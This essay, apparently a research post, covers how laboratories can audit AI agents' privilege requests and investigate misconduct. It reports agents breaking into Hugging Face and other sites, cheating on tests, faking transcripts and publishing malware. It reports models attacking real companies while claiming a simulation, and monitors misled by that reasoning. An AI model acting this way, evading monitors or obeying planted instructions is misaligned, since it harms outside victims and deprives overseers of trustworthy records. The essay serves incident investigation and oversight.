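OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the break-in to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Repairing the server in early July made sense if the problem was one flaw, but it was much less adequate if many agents had tasks they could not solve and would keep looking for new flaws. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198.

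The company has since removed the package server from the affected research environment and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It is setting a common standard for monitoring identity and access across its research systems, adding sensors to detect agents gaining privileges, and placing tripwires (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them). It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make these improvements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

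OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitoring during the investigation, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Unfamiliar misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

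The new rules for responding may matter more, because OpenAI already had alerts in June and July. After the most severe chain-of-thought alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the June 27 run, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its published plan does not describe separate credentials for each agent or a way for agents to request privileges, so it would not by itself produce the kind of audit trail described here.

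### Criticism from outside

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI has largely accepted this. Its incident summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report it published the same day says only that they "could have".

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, but says nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong post of METR's review, complained that the team was far too small and had not been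 allowed to investigate how agents became administrators of OpenAI's own systems.

METR's review strongly supports the account of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face. But it did not cover OpenAI's response or the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and it barely touched the administrator accounts of June 26, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in access records. Public information about these events comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents might show why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, and when agents created the rest of the 22 accounts.

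## What do stated reasons add, and when do they mislead?

The agents in the OpenAI incident never had to tell the company why they wanted administrator rights. If a broker had asked, they might have lied, and an approver might have believed them. A stated reason can still be useful evidence, because the agent commits to it before it acts. The broker saves the text with the time of the request, so the agent can't adjust it later to fit what it did.

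Explanations given afterwards are much easier to change through questioning. In one cybersecurity test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a fictional company to attack, but the model attacked a real company with almost the same name. Anthropic later replayed the run, paused it at various points and asked the model whether it had authorisation. The model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

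A reviewer can compare a stated reason with the task as the person who assigned it described it, the privilege itself, what the agent then did with the access, and what other agents needed for the same task. A reason that mentions one checkpoint doesn't justify access to all of them. If nineteen agents finished similar work without reading any weights, the twentieth needs a better explanation for reading them. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people, though, because copies of one model can share a bad habit, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

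All of this requires a reason specific enough to be wrong. "Needed for research" would fit almost any task and almost any later use.

### Probe-7's reason, confirmed and contradicted

Probe-7 wrote that it would extract activations from layer 20 of checkpoint 40,000 to train a probe for test awareness. A reviewer can use this to estimate the size of the output. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and layer 20 produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). If Probe-7 runs 3,000 prompts and saves only the last token's activations for each, the file will be about 49 megabytes. If it saves activations for every token of 500-token prompts, the file will be about 25 gigabytes.

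In the first version of the afternoon, the storage log shows the read at 14:11 and a new 49-megabyte file in the folder for task T-207 at 14:50. A small job then trains a classifier on that file, and nothing else uses the credential. The task is to find out when test awareness appears during training, so requests from other agents for checkpoints 30,000 and 50,000 would also support Probe-7's stated reason. The reviewer can check all this without reading the transcript. This is good evidence that Probe-7 used the checkpoint as it said it would, though it could still have trained the probe badly on purpose.

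In the second version, the request, the approvals and the read at 14:11 are the same, but no file of activations appears. At 14:40 the job writes 140 gigabytes to a shared folder that T-207 does not use. That is the size of the checkpoint, and more than five times the largest output that the stated reason could explain. A reviewer might take the file for a backup if no reason had been given, but here the trail contains a specific claim that turned out to be false. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a crash that led Probe-7 to save a copy for a second attempt, so the next step is to read the transcript.

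An agent that did both would be harder to detect. If Probe-7 saved the activations and also copied the checkpoint, its reason would be true but incomplete. The reviewer therefore has to look for uses that the reason does not explain, as well as the expected ones.

### When hospitals and the FBI asked for reasons

Hospitals have long experience with stated reasons. Many of their record systems have a break-glass option, which lets a doctor who urgently needs a restricted record open it by giving a reason.

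Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of health professionals. From May 2009, São João hospital in Porto showed a warning to staff outside this group who tried to open a genetic report, and required them to choose a reason or write their own. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted the attempts to open these reports up to the end of 2012. People outside the authorised group made 5,608 of the 6,175 attempts (91%), so attempts that were supposed to be exceptions were about ten times as common as authorised ones.

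The warning seems to have had some effect, since people gave up in 45% of those attempts, although some may have tried again later. The reasons given by those who continued were poor evidence. The most common, at 40%, was a ready-made option that the matter was urgent, followed at 27% by the option that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. The three people who used the override most hardly ever varied their answers. One chose the urgency option for 134 of 137 accesses, and another chose the group option all 131 times.

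An answer that never changes can't help a reviewer tell justified access from unjustified access, though it can reveal a bad access rule. In about half of the reasons they wrote themselves, people said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, they arguably should have had access from the start.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) had already found much the same in the access logs of a hospital record system. So many staff used the exceptions, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg thought the word "exception" no longer fitted. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users had done this. These figures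 probably come from Rostad and Edsberg's study.

Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because the log was huge and many of the reasons in it were ready-made or uninformative. Under Norwegian guidance in ehelse's *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, organisations should document the justification for each access of this kind and follow up every case as a departure from the rules. A hospital could do this for a few cases a week, but hardly for half of its records. By contrast, Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found that staff at two hospital trusts could still open mental health and addiction records after a patient's discharge without giving any reason, so an auditor would have no stated reason to check.

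The informative reasons in Rostad and Edsberg's logs helped identify needs that the normal rules had missed. A later thesis from the same line of research, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of care. A laboratory could apply this to agents. If every agent on a given kind of task justifies its request for checkpoints with the same sentence, the laboratory should probably grant that access when the task starts and revoke it when the task ends, so that approvers only have to read reasons for unusual requests.

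Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried to do without stated reasons, partly because writing them is a burden on staff. Their program searched the hospital's database for a path connecting the patient to the employee who opened the record. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he looked at her record. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if the database also connects Dave with that doctor. They tested the method on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. After adding working groups, inferred from which employees opened the same patients' records, they could explain more than 94% of the accesses.

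That figure is generous because it counts an access as explained if the same person had opened the same record before, so after one improper look, all the later ones would count as explained. When Fabbri and LeFevre considered only first accesses, a direct link to an appointment, visit or document explained 11%. Rules that the program found automatically, using more data and the working groups, explained about 73%. Fabbri and LeFevre checked for false explanations by adding random pairs of employees and patients to the log, but a nosy employee is more likely to look up a colleague than a random patient. A later review, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), lists a lack of validated metrics among the weaknesses of this early research. Even if the program explained 94% of accesses correctly, about 270,000 a week would remain unexplained.

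The idea should still transfer well to a laboratory. If the task tracker shows that a researcher assigned Probe-7 a task, T-207, that involves reading checkpoints, a program can explain Probe-7's request to read them without relying on anything Probe-7 wrote. This works only if Probe-7 can't edit the tracker.

FBI staff can search for information about Americans in communications that the US government collects under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which targets foreigners abroad. Staff used to be able to select a standard justification, but since autumn 2021 they have had to write one specific to the case before opening the contents of the results. Official counts of these searches fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 120,000 in the following year. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the written reasons, because the FBI tightened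 other rules at about the same time, and searches connected with one set of cyberattacks had inflated the earlier count. But an auditor can compare a specific reason with the case file, which is impossible with a standard phrase.

### The monitor that believed the agent

Automated reviewers can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

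Anthropic later ran the transcript through the offline monitor it uses to look for sabotage and recklessness by its own agents. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript first, and a second stage filters what it flags. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. In that run, it had relied on the monitored model's claim that the environment was simulated, and so treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

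An access broker could make the same mistake. "This is a test copy, so nothing real will be affected" is an ordinary thing to write in a request, and an approver who believes it may allow something they would otherwise refuse. The broker should check such a claim against its own list of test systems.

In a third incident, removing the reasoning would have made detection worse. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems, then realised they were real and stopped. The monitor would have flagged this run, but only because the model noticed and described the harm. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic suggests that the actions alone may not have made it clear that anyone had been harmed.

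### Does written reasoning show what drives a model?

Mythos 5 may have believed what it wrote, since Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the belief it stated doesn't seem to have been based on the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

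The belief doesn't seem to have determined the model's behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as before. If it had been acting only because it thought everything was simulated, it should have stopped more often. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the planned upload, but the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

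Older models left influences on their answers out of their reasoning in much less dramatic situations. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so a reader of the reasoning would usually not have learned why the model chose its answer.

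The problem may be growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to, and that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning. The institute nevertheless thinks that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models.

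Sometimes the stated reasoning matches the behaviour. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice to the target's system saying access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A more forceful note in the instructions reduced this to zero. Making the company look more real had almost no effect, as we would expect if the model continued because it assumed it had permission.

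A stated reason probably deserves less trust than a chain of thought, because a model writes the reason for whoever decides on the request, but uses its chain of thought at least partly to work on the problem. Asking for something easier to verify than a motive would help. If the broker required Probe-7 to name the person who authorised the access and cite the message authorising it, a reviewer could look up the message. Having to provide these details might also make an agent like Opus 4.7 notice that nobody had authorised the access.

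The request form could also restate the limits of the task. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A privilege request is a convenient time for a reminder because it comes just before the model would use the privilege.

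### Models that judge other models' requests

Coding tools already use models to make some of these decisions. Codex's auto-review of requests for elevated permissions is close to what an access broker does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an auto mode that covers more. A classifier examines every proposed action that no explicit rule allows, and refuses any that match a blocking rule. The agent learns the outcome and the reason, and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the tool asks the user whether to approve the action.

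Anthropic tested auto mode on the three incidents described above. The results come from old transcripts because Anthropic does not use the classifier in cybersecurity evaluations, where it would flag too much.

| Incident | Offline monitor with reasoning | Offline monitor without reasoning | Actions that auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | 66% |
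| Opus 4.7 | About 50% flagged during the attack | No figure published | 55% |
| Research model | Run flagged | Nothing flagged | 7% |

Anthropic thinks auto mode may have done badly on the research model because its instructions tell it not to block the intended activities of hacking exercises, and this run looked unusually like a normal exercise. Such a broad exemption has the same weakness as the "urgent" button in Porto, because it fits bad cases as well as good ones.

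The models also reacted differently to being refused. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again, and auto mode blocked that too. This is a good argument for an access broker to keep the reasons agents gave for requests it refused. If Probe-7 asked for a checkpoint to train a probe, was refused, and then asked for the same checkpoint to make a backup, at least one of the two reasons would need explaining. Telling the agent why the broker refused makes this test less reliable, because the agent can use the information to write a more acceptable reason next time. But it also helps an honest agent correct a request that was too broad.

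### Judging the request before reading the reason

Judging a request before reading the stated reason can limit the influence of a persuasive explanation. For Probe-7, the reviewing model would first see task T-207 as the researcher wrote it, along with the privilege, the checkpoint, the duration and any earlier requests. It would decide whether the task called for this access. After the broker recorded that verdict, the model would read the stated reason and give a second one. If the verdict changed from refusal to approval, a person would check whatever fact had changed it.

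The Mythos 5 result is the best evidence that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, because the same monitor flagged far more of the run when it did not have access to that reasoning. However, Anthropic does not report how many harmless actions the monitor would flag without the reasoning. If it flagged half of them too, the result would be weak evidence that the monitor can recognise misalignment.

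Some legitimate requests will also look strange without an explanation. Fabbri and LeFevre found that their program most often failed to explain accesses by certain groups of staff, including the nurses who help with intravenous lines. These nurses work across many departments, and the data did not record why each one treated a patient. An agent that repairs other agents' failed runs would likewise keep asking for access that has no obvious connection with its own task. The second verdict would give such an agent a chance to explain.

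The second verdict also keeps what was useful in the research model's case. If an agent admits to harm or describes a plan that goes beyond its task, the reviewer should be free to become more suspicious at once. A reason that makes the request look safer should count only if it points to something the reviewer can confirm elsewhere, such as a message from the researcher or an entry in the task tracker. This would slow some honest agents, but it would prevent an agent from getting a privilege just by writing a convincing paragraph.

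The first verdict depends on how well the task is described. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, so a reviewer would have had little to compare the actions with. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to put the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitor the same scope. For Probe-7, the researcher could list in T-207 which checkpoints the agent may read and where it may save the results.

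## How does a reviewer get from a suspicious record to a finding of misalignment?

In one version of the Probe-7 example, the agent got permission to read checkpoint 40,000, said it would train a small probe, and then wrote 140 gigabytes to a shared folder that its task did not use. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish misalignment. Probe-7 may have made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a file. The cluster's software may have made the copy automatically, or a researcher may have asked for it.

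A reviewer chooses which records to examine, links the grant to its consequences, rebuilds the order of events, compares these explanations and then decides what the laboratory should do. But the laboratory should immediately revoke the credential, lock the folder and suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records, before anyone knows why the file exists. Similarly, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, the day it began reviewing them, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

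### Choosing the records

A review can start from an alarm, a random sample or a search for a known kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found the three incidents involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the unreleased research model.

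The earliest of these break-ins happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Once someone looked, finding them took only a day. Waiting for complaints would not have helped, because the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

The search also missed some transcripts. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken administrator control of an outside machine and read one person's private information.

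This led to a search of 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that this scan uncovered them. The scan found them again, and nothing else as severe.

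The search found the four known cases again, which is a useful check that it works. That is only four cases, though, and all came from tests built by the same outside company. The first scan also discarded any run without signs of internet access. The result therefore gives some reassurance that there were no further break-ins of this kind, but it is hardly evidence about sabotage inside the laboratory.

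An audit trail of grants can make it easier to choose which records to review. For example, a laboratory can use the broker's list to see which agents could have copied checkpoint 40,000. The trail would not have helped Anthropic in July, because those agents had internet access through a configuration mistake rather than a grant. Network logs would have been a better place to start.

Outsiders can sometimes choose records that a laboratory has not searched or has not reported on, as OpenAI's case shows. In early September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about cheating on tests. MacDonald (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had not disclosed this. Within a week, researchers had found similar activity on at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s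 rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (2026), though the title of Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) gives a lower figure. Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was reviewing its agents' activity and had so far found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face attack.

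Three weeks later, the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the activity went back to March and that Asymmetric had started investigating only days before. Most of the data was public, so much of this activity was probably far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear how much of it OpenAI had already found and chosen not to publish. Either OpenAI had found most of it and failed to disclose it, or its own review was missing things that a small company could find in a few days.

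### Linking the grant to what followed

Aviation investigators have long had methods for tracing an accident back through a chain of causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach and listed what an investigator would need to apply it to an agent:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers.
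- **System documentation and access:** the exact model version and settings, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.
- **Tool information:** what each tool let the agent do, its state before and after, any errors, and how the agent got access to it.

The grant record belongs mainly in the last group. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to know whether an agent used credentials from the user or the developer, created its own account, or needed no credentials for the tool. For Probe-7, the broker's entry immediately shows which applies. The reviewer can then use the credential identifier, c-9041, to find the storage read, the cluster job and the machine that wrote the 140 gigabytes.

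The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack illustrates how hard this is without such identifiers. The reviewers had a copy of the agents' message board and wanted to know which agent had written each message. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. On their second visit, the reviewers tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the reviewers could find the author of only three, though OpenAI later found three more. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

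OpenAI then used a much simpler rule to choose 1,196 transcripts, selecting runs from the right week that mentioned the board's address. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. This time, the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely agent. METR concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because one of the 100 messages remained untraced, the true figure could be closer to 95%, but the new set clearly accounted for far more of the activity than the old one.

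The reviewers did not learn until the third visit, when they had the fuller set, that some agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a noticeably milder account.

A laboratory could use the same test on its own audit trail. It could draw 100 reads of model weights at random from the storage log and look for the grant that authorized each one, then draw 100 grants and look for their uses. If a tenth of the reads had no recorded grant, a reviewer could not treat a missing record as evidence that nothing happened.

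### Rebuilding the sequence

The order of events can rule out some explanations. Suppose that at 14:20 Probe-7 read a file containing a hidden instruction to back up any weights it could find. That might explain the copy at 14:40, but it can't explain why Probe-7 requested the checkpoint at 14:02.

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some activity was missing because agents' virtual computers occasionally reset to an earlier state, erasing the record of anything done after that state. METR estimates that this removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. A broker's timestamps would give a reviewer known times around which to place other actions, since the broker keeps running when an agent's machine resets.

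The records also have to be kept until a reviewer needs them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days as an example of existing practice. That period may suit customers' conversations, but an internal record kept for 30 days would have been deleted long before anyone looked for the January incident. Even the six months that Sharif's draft suggests for ordinary systems would have been too short.

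### Five explanations for one file

Once the sequence is established, the reviewer can compare explanations for the 140-gigabyte file. The table lists the evidence that would support each one. A rerun means restarting the model from a point in the transcript with one thing changed.

| Explanation | What the reviewer would find | Rerun that would test it | What the laboratory would do |
|---|---|---|---|
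| Honest error | A crash at 14:35, then a copy that Probe-7 mentions in its report | Remove the crash | Give agents a safe place for temporary copies |
| Planted instruction | Text about backing up weights, in a file that Probe-7 read before 14:40 | Remove the text | Find every other agent that read the file |
| Bad configuration | The same large file whenever anyone uses this loading program | None, because a person can run the program by hand | Fix the program |
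| Human order | A message asking Probe-7 for the copy | Remove the message | Ask the sender why |
| Misalignment | No crash, text or message that accounts for the copy | State clearly that Probe-7 must not copy weights | Suspend agents on the same model version and check their grants |

The conclusion in the bottom row is the hardest to establish, because it depends partly on finding no innocent explanation. A reviewer who has only part of the transcript might miss the message that contains one.

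Several explanations can also be true at once. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (such as training data and the software around the model), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and what the agent read) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a plan, and the term doesn't assume that the agent has a humanlike mind. In EchoLeak, a planted-instruction case, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. The email was a contextual factor, the lack of an effective filter was a system factor, and Copilot's failure to tell the email's text from its user's wishes may have been a cognitive error. Microsoft could reduce the risk by addressing any of the three.

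This framework is useful for finding things to fix, but it isn't quite enough to determine whether an agent is misaligned. It has no separate category for an agent that knowingly does what its developers would reject. That would count as a cognitive error, as would overlooking an error message.

The distinction between misalignment and honest error is also less clear than it appears in the table. Because the definition of misalignment covers means as well as ends, an agent that sincerely thinks it has permission can still be misaligned. In practice, a reviewer can separate the two by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known the facts. If Probe-7 stops copying weights as soon as it learns that the folder is off limits, better instructions may be enough, but if it carries on, the problem is much more serious.

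Misalignment is especially hard to judge when an agent may have been following orders from other agents. Agents on OpenAI's message board sent each other requests and assignments, and METR thinks they may have taken these for instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, some of them may have been doing roughly what their training rewarded, but in a setting where OpenAI never intended it. METR could not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

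### Rerunning the agent

Records show what an agent did, but not whether it would have acted differently in other circumstances. Anthropic investigated this by rerunning its models, a method it calls resampling. An investigator cuts the transcript just before the action of interest, changes one thing, and has the model continue many times. Another model counts how often the action occurs, and the investigator compares that count with the count from reruns of the unchanged transcript.

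For Probe-7, the reviewer would cut the transcript at 14:38 and rerun the agent from there. Suppose Probe-7 copies the checkpoint in 80 of 100 unchanged reruns, but in only 5 of 100 when the reviewer removes an error message about a crash. Then the crash probably caused the copy. If the reviewer leaves the crash in and adds a notice forbidding copies, and Probe-7 still copies the checkpoint in 78 of 100 reruns, honest error becomes an unlikely explanation.

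The unchanged reruns are important because a model's behaviour is partly random, so a single run may not be typical. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its research model had recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. The model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic reran the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which means the original outcome was lucky. An investigator who ran only 20 reruns would have had about a one in three chance of never seeing the model stop.

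It is unclear how worrying 5.5% is. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have about a two in three chance of stopping within 200. But if the same bad judgement kept recurring, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Changing the evidence helped explain why the model had stopped. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and always did when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time, which suggests that interfering with the reasoning may have some effect regardless of the wording. Without this comparison, an investigator might attribute the whole change to what the statement said.

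Reruns can also show how much the task itself contributed to the behavior. The research model had started looking for other targets after the test's own target machine shut down. Anthropic reran the episode from soon after the shutdown, with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit when its target became unreachable, but a configuration mistake kept the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. These attempts are a large part of why Anthropic considers that incident less worrying than the others.

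Reruns have weaknesses. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, and these may not have been realistic. Reruns also keep the earlier part of the transcript, so a model that has already misbehaved for hours may simply continue in the same way.

The investigator also needs access to the model, which METR did not have. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that METR could only read what the agents had written, and could not test what would have changed their behaviour. A laboratory could instead keep such a model in a sealed environment for investigators, which is close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

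### Asking the model and looking inside it

Interrupting a rerun to ask the model a question takes less effort than testing its behaviour, but the answers depend heavily on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

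Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 had explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's translation indicated that the environment was real. The translations sometimes contain fabricated content, so it seems right that Anthropic treats the result as weak support for what it found by other means.

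### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic largely accepted that the models believed what they wrote about being in a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: biased reasoning, which meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, which meant continuing to try to finish a task even when this could cause harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

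In September, the misconfiguration still explained how the models could reach outside systems, but it didn't explain why they carried on after seeing signs that those systems were real. The July post treated operational failure and misalignment as competing explanations, but both were true.

The evidence was different for each model. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said yes about 88% of the time soon after it committed to publishing a malicious software package, but almost 0% of the time by the point it published the package, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. A model weighing the evidence fairly should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

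The research model looks somewhat better, because it spent a long time testing whether its environment was real. But it counted only 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while separate copies that saw the same items one at a time counted 66%. In replays of this period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the mistake wasn't a fluke. Opus 4.7 comes closest to honest error, since it mostly held back when Anthropic added evidence that it had no permission. Even so, it was reckless, because it attacked a company and questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

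Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions. A useful finding should include this kind of detail, because "misaligned" alone would cover both these models and one that was secretly copying its own weights. A laboratory should respond very differently to the two cases.

The new diagnosis also led Anthropic to examine its training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. It released the version without them because it worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found that version more usable. Later, Anthropic took a copy of the model from partway through training and gave it a broader set of these exercises. The copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a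 scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause.

If Anthropic had kept its July diagnosis, it could have closed the network connection, written clearer prompts and considered the matter largely settled. The next model might then have had the same fault. The fault now seems reduced but not gone. In a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. They did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

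### Who should review?

A laboratory's own staff know its systems best, but they have reasons to prefer a finding of configuration error to one of misalignment, since a configuration error is less embarrassing and cheaper to fix. I think haste is enough to explain Anthropic's first diagnosis, but a reviewer under commercial pressure could easily make the same mistake and never revisit it.

OpenAI has begun to report more of what it finds. In September it published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. In one case, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, just to get a citation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan,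 2026) called it a step in the right direction but said it "remains internal and voluntary".

Outside reviewers have fewer reasons to protect the laboratory, but they depend on it for access. Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but a reviewer with a legal right to the records would not have had to worry about being invited back.

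METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

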